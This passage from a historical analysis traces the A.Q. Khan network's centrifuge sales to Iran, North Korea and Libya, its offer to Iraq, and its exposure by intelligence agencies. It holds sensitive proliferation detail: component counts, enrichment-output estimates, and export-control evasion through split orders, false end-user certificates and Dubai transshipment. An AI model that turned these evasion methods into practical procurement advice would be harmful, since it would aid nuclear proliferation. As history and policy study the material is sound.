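Most of what we know about these purchases originated in statements by Iran, which had misled inspectors before. In February 2003, Iranian officials said that centrifuge work had begun only in 1997 and had relied on published information and computer modelling. The IAEA's experts concluded that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, that way. In August 2003, Iran admitted that it had launched the programme in 1985 and received drawings of the P-1 centrifuge around 1987.

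For its 2007 report, the agency therefore compared Iran's statements with purchase records, documents and interviews with network members. It concluded that Iran's account of the 1987 purchase was consistent with this evidence, but it still did not know who had written the handwritten page.

The IAEA was more guarded about Iran's account of the following years. Iran said that only three researchers worked on the P-1 between 1987 and 1993, with little money. It said they tried to understand how centrifuges behave, assemble them and make components, without asking the network for help. The IAEA called these statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning it had found nothing to contradict them. It is hard to confirm from outside that the team was so small, since a larger secret one might have left no purchase records. The agency also still wanted to know how uranium particles had got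 onto equipment at an Iranian technical university.

The agency said it could not yet determine the original purpose of parts of Iran's programme, because enriched uranium can be used in both reactor fuel and weapons. It was also still checking whether Iran had declared everything.

### An offer to Iraq, and the states that declined

While Iran's three researchers were struggling with the P-1, an intermediary was offering Khan's services to Iraq. The evidence is a set of Iraqi memos from October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group Regarding a Letter* (1990). An intelligence officer wrote that Khan would provide designs for a nuclear bomb, help with enrichment, and obtain equipment from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. The officer thought Khan and the intermediary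 wanted money.

The go-between was a Pakistani called Malik Zahid, who said he worked for a company owned by Khan's brother, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB*. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) reports the price as $5 million in advance, plus a ten percent commission on all materials bought through the network. Under these terms, the network would have earned money from the designs and then from every pump or machine tool Iraq bought through it.

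The Iraqis suspected a trap. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the nuclear weapons programme, noted that his staff usually ignored such proposals because hostile parties still used entrapment. Pakistan was also an American ally. His office still asked the intelligence service to make sure that nobody was testing Iraq, and to obtain a sample of the detailed design and the calculations behind it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan’s Bomb Offer to Saddam’s Iraq* (2010) says that the programme's final instructions focused on weapon design because it most needed help there. The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010) quotes an official's note in the margin of one paper, which mentions an assurance from the intelligence service that the offer was not a sting.

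Iraq's former programme leaders later insisted they had never received a sample. They may have run out of time, since the Gulf War began in January 1991. UN inspectors found the papers in 1995 at a farm owned by Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making an offer, and the IAEA could not settle the matter before its inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

The memos are good evidence that Iraqi officials received an offer in Khan's name, but weaker evidence that Khan had approved it, because an intermediary could have used his name to collect $5 million. However, the network later gave Libya bomb designs as well as centrifuge technology, which makes the offer to Iraq easier to believe.

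Other governments reportedly turned down the network's offers. Albright and Hinderstein write that Egypt is believed to have declined one. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that middlemen had approached Syria but never supplied anything, though outsiders had not been able to check this. Saudi Arabia may also have received an offer. Khan's visits to 18 countries between 1997 and 2003 led to much speculation about other customers, but they are poor evidence that he sold anything there.

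### The second sale to Iran

According to the IAEA's report of September 2005, an employee of an Iranian company received an oral offer of centrifuge technology in 1993. Iran said the company existed to buy computer equipment for the state planning organisation. The head of that organisation realised he had no mandate for such a deal and reported it to higher authorities, and the offer reached the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran (AEOI). In 2007 the IAEA still could not confirm that the network had made the first approach. Iran and key members of the network had given different accounts of how the deal began.

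It is clearer that Iran got components for 500 P-1s and another set of P-1 drawings. The IAEA concluded, partly from interviews with Libyan officials and network members, that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods but that they went to Iran instead, between 1994 and 1996. This fits the idea that some of them were surplus Pakistani machines, because the network could have filled a Libyan order from Pakistani stock. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 500 P-1s could make, in a year, about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb.

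Accounts of the shipments conflict. A former AEOI official remembered two, in March 1994 and July 1996. The shipping documents that Iran produced in 2005 listed four, all in 1994 and 1995, and gave few details of the contents. They also dated the first delivery to January 1994, nine months before the date Iran had given for the first meeting with the sellers. Iran then said that one of its representatives had made two earlier trips, in August and December 1993, and stamps in his passport appeared to support this.

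The second set of drawings worried inspectors. If Iran already had the P-1 design, a duplicate might mean that another, undeclared group had needed a copy. The agency's later finding about Libya suggests that the network had simply put the package together for a customer who had no drawings, and so included a set.

Many of the components were poor. Iran says that its officials met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about the parts and to ask how to run the machines. In 1997 the network replaced one batch of faulty parts, so it did provide some support after the sale, though not very good support. The AEOI's questions are some of the best evidence that Iran really was having trouble, because few governments would ask a black-market dealer for help with a machine they had already mastered.

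### The P-2 drawings

At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of general drawings for the P-2. Iran said this was compensation for the bad P-1 components, and key members of the network confirmed it to the IAEA. Another copy of the drawings cost the network almost nothing, far less than replacing parts for 500 centrifuges. The gift might also have led to more sales, because a customer building the P-2 would need maraging steel and other goods that were hard to buy.

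Iran said that it did nothing with the P-2 drawings until 2002. It blamed a shortage of specialists and changes in the AEOI's management, and said that it had to get the P-1 working first. In the IAEA's June 2004 report, the agency's experts questioned why Iran would invest in obtaining the design and then leave it alone for so long. They also doubted that Iran could have gone from drawings to tests of modified P-2s in less than a year, as it claimed.

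The experts' first point became weaker once the network's members confirmed that the drawings were compensation, because Iran had less reason to hurry with a design it had not set out to buy. The second point is harder to dismiss. The owner of a private Tehran company, whom the AEOI hired in 2002, said that he first saw the drawings early that year. He decided that Iran could not make the P-2's steel rotor, switched the design to carbon composite, and produced seven rotors before the AEOI ended his contract in March 2003. That was fast for someone who had just seen the design, though he tested the rotors only mechanically, without uranium.

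Iran's account of the P-2 centrifuge kept changing. Iran left the P-2 out of the supposedly full account of its programme that it gave the IAEA in October 2003. It then said the drawings had arrived in 1994, later in about 1995, and finally in 1996. In 2005 it also said it had not discussed the P-2 with the network at their meetings from 1996 to 1999, which is hard to reconcile with receiving the drawings at a meeting in 1996.

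By 2007 the IAEA had no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 centrifuges or their components between 1996 and 2002, and it had been unable to substantiate an earlier sign of such purchases. It judged Iran's account of the contractor's work after 2002 to be consistent with its own findings. The IAEA had therefore checked the contractor's work fairly thoroughly, but its view of the six quiet years before that work rested mainly on the lack of evidence of purchases.

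### An order for tens of thousands of magnets

The contractor could find most of what he needed in Iran, but he had to look abroad for bearings, oils and magnets. In 2002 he obtained magnets from Asian suppliers. Iran later told inspectors that it had imported no P-2 components, but had withdrawn that claim by June 2004. The contractor also asked a European intermediary about 4,000 more magnets and hinted at much larger orders. A Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the Iranians had "dangled the prospect of buying tens of thousands of magnets". By the diplomat's count of magnets per machine, 4,000 would have been enough for 2,000 centrifuges.

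That did not look much like a small research project with seven rotors. The contractor said he had mentioned large numbers to attract the supplier and get a better price. This is a common bargaining tactic, but it could also be a convenient excuse for someone buying for a plant.

The contractor got 150 magnets, and the suppliers cancelled his orders for tens of thousands more. After his contract ended, he tried again on behalf of the AEOI and failed. The IAEA found this account consistent with its own investigations but did not say why the suppliers cancelled. The quantities may have made them suspicious, or a government may have warned them. Iran may have had the P-2 drawings for six years and still been unable to buy one of the parts in bulk.

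### What went to North Korea

North Korea's purchases are much harder to reconstruct than Iran's. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea soon expelled international inspectors, so the IAEA could not question its officials or examine its records as it did in Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006), official American statements leave little doubt that Pakistan and North Korea cooperated, but the scale of the trade and the role of Pakistan's government remain unclear. Both countries at first denied any nuclear transfer.

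Albright and Hinderstein think the evidence strongly suggests that North Korea received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers. North Korean engineers could have checked their own parts against the samples, and the lists would have spared buyers years of searching. Like Iran in 1987, North Korea would have had to do most of the work itself.

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, eventually confirmed the transfer, though his numbers varied. In 2005 he told The New York Times that Khan had exported "probably a dozen" centrifuges, according to AFP (2005). Dawn reported that when another interviewer asked him about reports of around 20, he said Khan had passed on "parts and complete" machines but he could not remember exactly how many. His 2006 memoir gives the number as "nearly two dozen" P-1s and P-2s, as quoted in The Quint's extract from a book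 by Hassan Abbas. So few centrifuges could not make a useful amount of bomb material, but American officials believed they were enough for North Korea to copy the design.

Musharraf was unsure whether Khan had also supplied uranium gas. He thought it hardly mattered, because one or two cylinders would not be enough for a weapon. But they could still have been useful for testing a first centrifuge.

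Who knew about the shipments is still disputed. In 2004 Khan confessed that he alone was responsible. *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery* (Ahmad, 2008) reported that Khan now said the army had supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the body in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, called this "absolutely wrong, false", according to AFP, though he accepted that the transfer had happened while Musharraf was in power. Khan was under house arrest and wanted to share the blame, and Kidwai was defending his own institution. Crates of centrifuges could hardly have left a Pakistani airport without any official noticing, but that doesn't show that anyone at the top had approved the shipment.

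Accounts also differ on what North Korea gave in return. American press reports suggested that Pakistan had swapped centrifuge technology for help with longer-range missiles. Musharraf acknowledged that Pakistan had bought ballistic missiles and missile technology from North Korea, but described this as a separate deal between the two governments. Fox News (2015) reported Khan as saying that Pakistan had paid for North Korean missiles after its 1999 conflict with India at Kargil, and that the government had first tried to return them to avoid paying. These may not have been the longer-range missiles in the alleged swap. Even if Pakistan paid in full for every missile, somebody could have added the centrifuges to get a better price or faster delivery. Nobody has published a contract or payment record that would settle the question.

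The IAEA eventually supported the basic claim. In a 2011 passage that the Foreign Policy Association quotes, it said North Korea had acquired some of its enrichment technology and information through the same clandestine network.

### From drawings to running machines

If Khan's own dates are right, Pakistan was the fastest of the network's customers, first enriching uranium a little over two years after he left the Netherlands. Iran received its P-1 drawings in 1987 and first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge twelve years later, in 1999. It ran up to 19 machines in 2002 and was finishing its first 164-machine cascade in October 2003. By late 2007 it had 18 such cascades.

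Pakistan and Iran both started from stolen designs that worked, so the designs alone can't explain the difference. Pakistan had Khan, who had read the original documents, seen the plant at Almelo and met the suppliers, and its government was in a great hurry. Iran, by its own account, had three researchers who had done none of these things. The difference may be smaller than it looks if Iran hid some of its early work.

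Components for 500 centrifuges began to arrive in Iran in 1994, and about five years later Iran ran a centrifuge on uranium gas. It had spent the seven years before 1994 working with little more than drawings and a few parts. After 1994, its engineers could study many more components and take their problems to the sellers. Iran also put more people on the work after 1997, so it is impossible to say how much of its faster progress came from the network.

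If Khan is right that a shipment left in 2000, North Korea took at most about ten years to build the centrifuge plant it showed foreign visitors in 2010. This is only a rough upper limit. The IAEA could not confirm that the plant's centrifuges were running, and North Korea may have had others working long before then.

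## How the network tried to supply Libya with a complete plant, 1984 to 2003

Iran and North Korea bought designs and samples and did most of the building themselves. Libya lacked the engineers and factories to do that, so Khan and his partners eventually agreed to deliver an entire enrichment plant, ready to run. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) calls this the network's most ambitious sale and notes that normally only states or large corporations in industrialised countries take on such a project.

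### From a refusal to an order for 10,000 machines

The fullest account of the Libyan contracts is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). It draws on statements by Libya, shipping and payment documents, and interviews with members of the network.

Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, at a meeting with a senior Libyan official. The official thought the work was too demanding for Libya's scientists and industry, and Libya did not take up the offer. The official was probably right, since Libya's own centrifuge project still had no working machine when its foreign expert left in 1992.

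The offer came surprisingly early, three years before the first sale to Iran and only about a year after Pakistan, by Khan's own account, first made weapons-grade uranium. Khan was apparently willing to sell well before his European partners had any reason to worry about losing Pakistani orders.

Khan met another senior Libyan official between late 1989 and January 1991, and this time they agreed on a deal for the L-1, Libya's name for the P-1. In January 1991 Libya received some drawings and components but no complete centrifuge. A month later it set up a committee of scientists to assess what it had received. Libya has said that the deal went no further because its leaders felt Khan's information was not worth what they had paid, and because the UN embargo of 1992 then obstructed it. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and some of it later went to Iran.

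Libya left all these early contacts out of the timeline it gave inspectors in December 2003, when it was promising to disclose everything. It supplied the details only after the IAEA heard about the contacts from network members in early 2007. The year before, Albright and Hinderstein had described Libya's account as credible. Libya said it had lost most of the paperwork in repeated reorganisations. The evidence for the later contracts is better because inspectors could compare Libya's statements with the equipment and payment records.

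In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its programme and went back to the network for the more advanced L-2, Libya's name for the P-2. In 1997 it received its first delivery, 20 assembled L-1s and parts for another 200. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who organised much of the Libyan business, dated the start of the dealings to that year. He told Malaysian police that he and Khan had met the head of Libya's nuclear programme in Istanbul, according to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Tahir may not have known about the earlier contacts.

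The L-1s could not have given Libya a bomb in any reasonable time. Albright and Shire (2008), in *Iran Installing More Advanced Centrifuges at Natanz Pilot Enrichment Plant*, put the output of a P-1 in Pakistan at about two SWU a year. At that rate, all 220 machines could have made roughly two kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. They were useful mainly for practice, which Libya's engineers needed, since they took until October 2000 to run a single L-1 successfully.

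Two L-2s arrived in September 2000, a month before that test. Libya ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the vacuum equipment, piping, drive systems and everything else needed to run them. The IAEA says Libya placed the order after the two machines arrived, while Albright and Hinderstein date it to the late 1990s. The earlier date seems more likely, at least for the planning, because Tahir was already looking for someone to make the pipework in late 1999. On either date, Libya's staff were still struggling with a single centrifuge of a simpler design when it committed to buying thousands of advanced ones.

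Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that Khan and his associates had sold Libya $100 million worth of technology over ten years. Saif al-Islam Qaddafi, a son of Libya's leader, said in a 2004 interview that Libya had spent $40 million, according to the Libya Herald (2012). The larger figure may include goods that Libya had ordered but not yet paid for.

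### The size of the plant

A P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so an order for 10,000 machines required a group of traders with no factory of their own to produce about a million parts.

Based on published figures, a P-2 centrifuge performs about five SWU a year, so the plant's 10,000 would have performed about 50,000. Albright and Hinderstein assume that a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 200 SWU, which gives an output of about 250 kilograms a year. In 2005 they wrote that the plant could supply roughly ten weapons a year, which works out at about 25 kilograms each. In 2006 they changed this to "more than 10".

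Other estimates are similar. Albright and Shire estimate that about 1,200 P-2s could make more than enough material for one weapon in a year, so 10,000 could make enough for at least eight. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 500 P-1s in Iran could make a quarter of the material for a bomb each year. That implies about 4,000 SWU per bomb, at which rate the Libyan plant could have supplied material for 12 bombs a year. Ten is therefore a reasonable middle figure. These estimates are not really independent, since Albright contributed to all of them. They also assume that every centrifuge runs all year without breaking down, which Libya was very unlikely to manage at first.

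Even at half that output, the plant would have been bigger than Pakistan's was thought to be before 1992. Libya could not easily have passed it off as a source of reactor fuel, because 50,000 SWU is about a third of what one large power reactor needs in a year, and Libya had no power reactor. It had discussed buying two from the Soviet Union in the early 1980s but never reached a final agreement. Libya eventually confirmed that it had wanted nuclear weapons.

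The plant would also have needed a great deal of uranium gas. Libya imported about two tonnes through the network in 2000 and 2001, after looking into importing 20. Two tonnes of gas made from natural uranium contains only about ten kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant had wasted none of it, the whole supply would have lasted about two weeks. Libya had bought more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger years before, but it had no facility to turn the concentrate into gas. The network had promised to supply the means to do that too, according to Albright and Hinderstein.

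### Thirteen countries and one warehouse district

Pakistan had old P-1s to spare, but there is no sign that it had thousands of spare P-2s, so the network decided to have most of the Libyan order made outside Pakistan. The IAEA found that the know-how came from one source and that intermediaries coordinated the rest, contracting out manufacturing to workshops elsewhere. It listed 13 countries where people or firms had made or shipped the goods: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

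About half a dozen workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East did most of the important work. Albright and Hinderstein explain that the network chose each one for the kind of part it could make. A workshop would import the metal or smaller components it needed, make its part, and send it to Dubai with a false end-user certificate. The network repackaged the goods there and sent them on to Libya. The workshop did not need to see the rest of the centrifuge or know that its part was for one.

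Khan had also split up his orders in the 1970s, but among European firms that often worked for Urenco and might recognise a centrifuge part. Most of the new suppliers were less likely to recognise one, and their governments were less likely to check. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had few controls on such exports. South Africa and Turkey were members, so firms in other member states could sell to them with hardly any questions about the final use.

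The IAEA noticed that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, which made it easier to share. Its inspectors were more worried that some of the files concerned nuclear weapons.

The network used Dubai for shipping, meetings and payments. The city's free trade zone had few meaningful controls on goods passing through, and Albright and Hinderstein write that most of the items found in Libya had gone through it, some more than once. Khan and Tahir met the Libyans in Dubai several times. Swiss prosecutors said that the owners of a South African company had received a one-million-euro advance there for centrifuge parts, according to AFP's *Swiss court allows release of evidence in Libyan nuclear probe* (2006).

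Tahir took over his family's trading company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, where he got to know Khan and some of his European suppliers. He told police that his first nuclear job was in 1994 or 1995, when Khan asked him to forward two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. An Iranian brought about $3 million in cash to Dubai in two briefcases, and it was kept in an apartment Khan used on his visits.

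Tahir described the network as a loose group with no head or deputy head, but as a suspected deputy he had an interest in saying so. Albright and Hinderstein report that investigators identified him as its chief organiser and "money man", and the dealings with the workshops in Malaysia and South Africa support this account.

### Oil and gas parts from Malaysia

Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, was part of a Malaysian oil-services group and had a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with about 30 permanent staff. In 2001 Tahir dropped a plan to have parts made in Turkey and offered SCOPE the work. He said the parts were for the oil and gas industry and that the customer was in Dubai.

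In April 2002 SCOPE hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had recommended, as a technical consultant. Tinner's father, Friedrich, had been in contact with Khan since 1975, according to Swiss prosecutors quoted in AP's *Swiss nuke smugglers who aided CIA avoid more jail*. The Malaysian police alleged that Friedrich made some centrifuge components himself, found firms in Europe to make others, and arranged for them to reach Libya through Dubai. Friedrich and his other son, Marco, also helped supply the machine tools that Urs installed at SCOPE.

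SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore branch of a German metals company and made it into 14 types of part. It sent the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE made 15 percent of all the components destined for Libya, which is consistent with 14 types out of about 100.

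In October 2003 Italian authorities removed five containers from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya, and found SCOPE's parts inside. The police listed about 25,000 parts, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge needs one casing, that was enough for a little over a fifth of Libya's order. But none of SCOPE's parts belonged to the rotor, which the police said SCOPE did not have the skill to make.

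Dawn's *Khan network supplied N parts made in Europe Southeast Asia*, however, reported that the aluminium rotors for Libya's 200 extra L-1s came from Malaysia. If so, they must have come from a workshop other than SCOPE's, because those parts reached Libya in 1997 and SCOPE had no production facility until 2001.

SCOPE's managers said they had thought the order was legitimate and had not known that they were making centrifuge parts or that anything was going to Libya. Tahir's account supports them. The Inspector General of Police reported that neither Tahir nor Tinner had told the company the real purpose of the order, and that only the two of them knew about the onward shipments.

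Tahir and the police agree, but neither was a neutral source. Tahir had a Malaysian wife and permanent residence in Malaysia, so he had little to gain by incriminating a local company. In much of their press release, the police argue that SCOPE and Malaysia had broken no law, that others had exaggerated the factory's importance, and that most of the culprits were Europeans.

SCOPE's actions are better evidence of its innocence. It packed the parts in wooden boxes with its own logo, which a company hiding its involvement would probably have avoided. The aluminium was not on a control list. Malaysia's nuclear experts looked at photographs of the seized parts and said even they found it difficult to be sure what the parts were for.

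On the other hand, Tinner behaved oddly for a man making oil and gas equipment. He took back his drawings as soon as a part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. The staff had accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets, which is not unusual in precision engineering.

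The paperwork was a little strange too. A delivery note from August 2002 is addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, a trading company in Dubai, but on Tinner's instructions the goods went to Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) names a Malaysian associated with SCOPE as one of the people in charge of buying the aluminium, alongside Tinner, though this doesn't show that he knew what it was for. A manager who had wondered about any of this could have asked Tinner who the final customer was, but the police found no sign that anyone was suspicious.

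Tinner's claim to ignorance is much weaker. Swissinfo's *Swiss engineer arrested in Libyan nuclear probe* reported that, according to his family, he did not know where the parts were going. If so, it is hard to see why he removed the evidence so carefully, and all three Tinners later accepted the charges in a deal with Swiss prosecutors.

### Pipework from South Africa

Tradefin Engineering, in Vanderbijlpark near Johannesburg, built the system of pipes, pumps and valves that would feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and take it out again. Its owner, Johan Meyer, had worked on South Africa's own enrichment programme in the 1980s.

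The contract began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. The guests included Gerhard Wisser, a German who ran an engineering consultancy in South Africa and needed money for a divorce, and Gotthard Lerch, formerly of Leybold-Heraeus, who had supplied Pakistan in the 1980s. Tahir asked Wisser whether his company could make "certain pipe work systems", supposedly for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates. Wisser's company no longer did such work, so Tahir offered him a commission, eventually $1 million, to find another company that would. Wisser later told police that he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that".

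Wisser took the job to Meyer. Wisser, his employee Daniel Geiges and Meyer had known one another since the apartheid government's nuclear programme, according to a South African charge sheet that the Mail & Guardian (2006) obtained. Prosecutors alleged that Lerch's employer had also secretly supplied a valve to that programme. These men already knew how an enrichment plant worked and how to get round sanctions.

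Meyer's firm spent about three years on the system. The first drawings from Pakistan were so poor that he complained to Wisser, who lent him Geiges to improve them. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and insisted that Wisser relay messages and payment requests by telephone. By May 2003 the steel structure was two storeys high, and two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week testing it. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who the customer was, but they did not answer, and he then received a payment from Libya.

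Meyer's workers photographed the system, took it apart and packed it in 11 shipping containers in the order needed to reassemble it. Meyer was still waiting for a shipping address when the network collapsed, and police found the containers at his factory in September 2004. A South African official valued the equipment at about $33 million.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the system could serve 1,000 centrifuges and that the finished plant could have made enough uranium for several bombs a year. By the earlier calculation, 1,000 P-2s would make about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one bomb. Libya would have needed ten such systems, or one much larger system, for its full order.

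Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he knew he was building something for an enrichment plant. His lawyer said Meyer did not know which country it was for, and pointed out that he had done the work where any visitor to the factory could see it. But the payment came from Libya, so he must at least have had a strong clue.

Wisser and Geiges at first claimed they thought the equipment was for a water purification plant, but a magistrate said the claim lacked "the ring of truth". Wisser dropped that story in September 2007, when he pleaded guilty to making centrifuge plant components for Libya and Pakistan. He named Khan, Tahir and Lerch as his partners, according to US Embassy Pretoria's *AQ Khan Trial* (2007). Geiges still maintained his innocence at that point.

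German prosecutors alleged that Lerch arranged the South African contracts and received about €28 million from the Libyan business, half of it profit. They also said those involved drew up contracts for a water purification plant in Jordan as a disguise, as Dawn's *Briton accused of helping Libya build N bomb* reported. In 2008, a court sentenced Lerch to five and a half years in prison.

Tahir, however, told the Malaysian police that Lerch had tried to get pipes from South Africa for Libya's machine workshop and had failed, even though Libya had already paid. When the police published this in February 2004, the pipework that Tahir himself had ordered was in containers at Meyer's factory. He may have been talking about other pipes. But if he was hiding the South African contract, his assurances about SCOPE also deserve less trust.

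### Motors and power supplies from Turkey

Less is known about the Turkish workshops. According to Albright and Hinderstein, they imported smaller components from Europe and elsewhere and assembled them into motors, power supplies and ring magnets. A centrifuge needs a carefully controlled electricity supply to spin steadily, so this work was more specialised than making casings.

Tahir named two Turkish engineers. He said that Gunas Jireh, who had once worked for the German company Siemens, supplied aluminium castings and a dynamo at Khan's request. He also said that Selim Alguadis, who had known Khan since the 1980s, supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. The Inspector General of Police published these allegations without a reply from either man. He added that some companies that had supplied components to the named middlemen did not know their real use, but he did not say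 which companies. Alguadis's long acquaintance with Khan would make it harder to believe that he did not know, but electrical cabinets have many ordinary uses.

The Turkish goods got through. Tahir said that Jireh's consignment was on the BBC China along with SCOPE's parts, and that the authorities let it continue to Libya. Two weeks later he arranged for Alguadis's cabinets to go to Libya through Dubai. Albright and Hinderstein also report that the ship carried many Turkish parts that nobody intercepted. The Americans had known to look for boxes from Malaysia but apparently did not know to look for Turkish ones too.

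### A workshop of Libya's own

The network also sold Libya a precision machine shop, called Machine Shop 1001 or Workshop 1001. Albright and Hinderstein write that Libya was originally supposed to use it to replace broken centrifuges or add new ones after the first 10,000 had arrived. Tahir said it was for making components that Libya could not obtain abroad. The plan may have changed as the network ran into difficulties, since the network could tell Libya to make whatever the contractors could not.

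Most of the machine tools and furnaces came from or through Spain and Italy, by way of Dubai. Some fell below the specifications on the control list for nuclear-related equipment but were adequate for making centrifuge parts, especially with the detailed manufacturing instructions the network supplied. Slebos had exploited the same gap in export controls in the Netherlands.

According to Tahir, Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had set up Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai, designed the layout. Tahir also alleged that Griffin provided a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use the lathe. Griffin and his son Paul, who later ran the company, denied having had any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

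Shipping records show that Gulf Technical Industries sent Tradefin a specialised lathe for making rotors in late 2000. Meyer's lawyer said that Tradefin had to abandon the rotor work because it could not get the right steel in South Africa. The lathe stayed in the factory until December 2001, when Meyer received instructions to send it back to Dubai. American officials later found it in Libya. The records do not show what Griffin knew about its purpose, though a rotor lathe is harder to explain than an ordinary one.

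Moving the lathe to Libya did not solve the problem, because Libya would still have needed the steel and people who could make rotors from it. The Tinner family gave the Libyans centrifuge data and technical training. Albright's 2023 case study describes this help as critical to the programme and almost invisible. Two training courses in Spain and some lessons from the Tinners could teach Libyan technicians to operate the tools, but were much less likely to teach them to make thousands of reliable rotors, which an experienced South African engineering firm had been unable to start making. In any case, Libya never unpacked the workshop.

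### What Libya had to show for it

The L-2 parts began to reach Libya in large quantities in December 2002. Libya kept buying parts through 2003, even while it was negotiating with the American and British governments about giving up its weapons programmes, according to Zawya (2004). By then it had many of the parts for thousands of centrifuges.

The IAEA found that Libya had received no rotating parts under its order for 10,000 L-2 centrifuges, so it could not assemble any of them. The only L-2 rotors in the country seem to have been samples. The Institute for Science and International Security's *P2 Rotor Assembly* describes two, the same number as the complete L-2s that arrived from Pakistan in 2000. One of those machines lacked the coating that protects it from uranium gas, so Libya could not have used it for enrichment.

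Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that Libya could have assembled the plant in another four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. That seems optimistic, because after three years of work the network had not delivered any of the 10,000 P-2 rotors it needed, and nobody knows where it expected to get them. Khan did know how to make the rotors, though, and Pakistan might have supplied some or found the right steel for a new contractor.

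Libya made more progress with the older L-1s. From late 2000 its engineers worked on installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but none was complete when Libya decided in April 2002 to move the equipment for security reasons.

In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein report that the design appeared to be for a Chinese warhead from the 1960s, and that it was too large for any missile Libya had. Libya said it had not worked on the design, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. The IAEA also concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

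Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on some centrifuge equipment, which could have meant that Libya had secretly used it. Libya said the traces had come with the equipment from abroad. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some centrifuge components for comparison, and the results supported Libya's explanation. As far as the inspectors could establish, Libya never put uranium gas into its centrifuges or enriched any uranium.

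## How the network was exposed and what governments changed, 2000 to 2012

American and British intelligence agencies were watching the network during most of its work for Libya, and they had heard about Khan's sales much earlier. *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) cites two former officials who said the CIA learned in 1989 that he was supplying Iran with centrifuge designs and parts. Robert Einhorn, who worked on nonproliferation at the State Department from 1991, said that officials knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was buying. They also thought his business with Iran had declined in the 1990s, the decade in which Iran received parts for 500 centrifuges.

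### Getting inside the network

Pakistan was hard to spy on, and its officials took steps to protect Khan's laboratory. The Libyan order made him easier to watch, because it forced him to use workshops in Malaysia and South Africa and to coordinate them from Dubai. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Americans most likely exploited this by listening to phone calls and reading emails. George Tenet, a former CIA director, later told an audience, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms."

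By April 2000 the agencies knew that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Five months later they learned that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts. In March 2002 they concluded that it had moved its base to Dubai and set up production in Malaysia, and a few months after that they judged it central to a Libyan nuclear weapons programme.

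The CIA also recruited the Tinners, the Swiss family that supplied the network with parts and machine tools. Friedrich Tinner told a Swiss court that he had made the first contact himself and expected his sons to join. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the family signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company, on 18 June 2003.

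Press reports had said that Urs Tinner began working for the CIA in 2000 or 2001. SCOPE, the Malaysian factory where he was a consultant, began shipping centrifuge parts in December 2002. If those reports are right, the CIA had a source in the factory and let the first shipments leave. Urs did not contradict his father in court, but he mostly refused to discuss the subject.

### Watching or acting

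Einhorn said the United States could have stopped the network, as officials then understood it, at any time. Officials argued over whether to act at once or keep watching until they could "pull it up by the roots". Acting early would have cut off deliveries, but dealers and workshops the agencies had not yet found could have carried on. It might also have revealed how the agencies were listening. A former intelligence officer said the National Security Agency risked losing a crucial source or a collection system costing millions of dollars.

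Washington delayed acting against the network partly to learn more about it, but also because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and was reluctant to do anything that might endanger that help. Richard Falkenrath, then on the National Security Council staff, remembered officials asking what Pakistan would tolerate.

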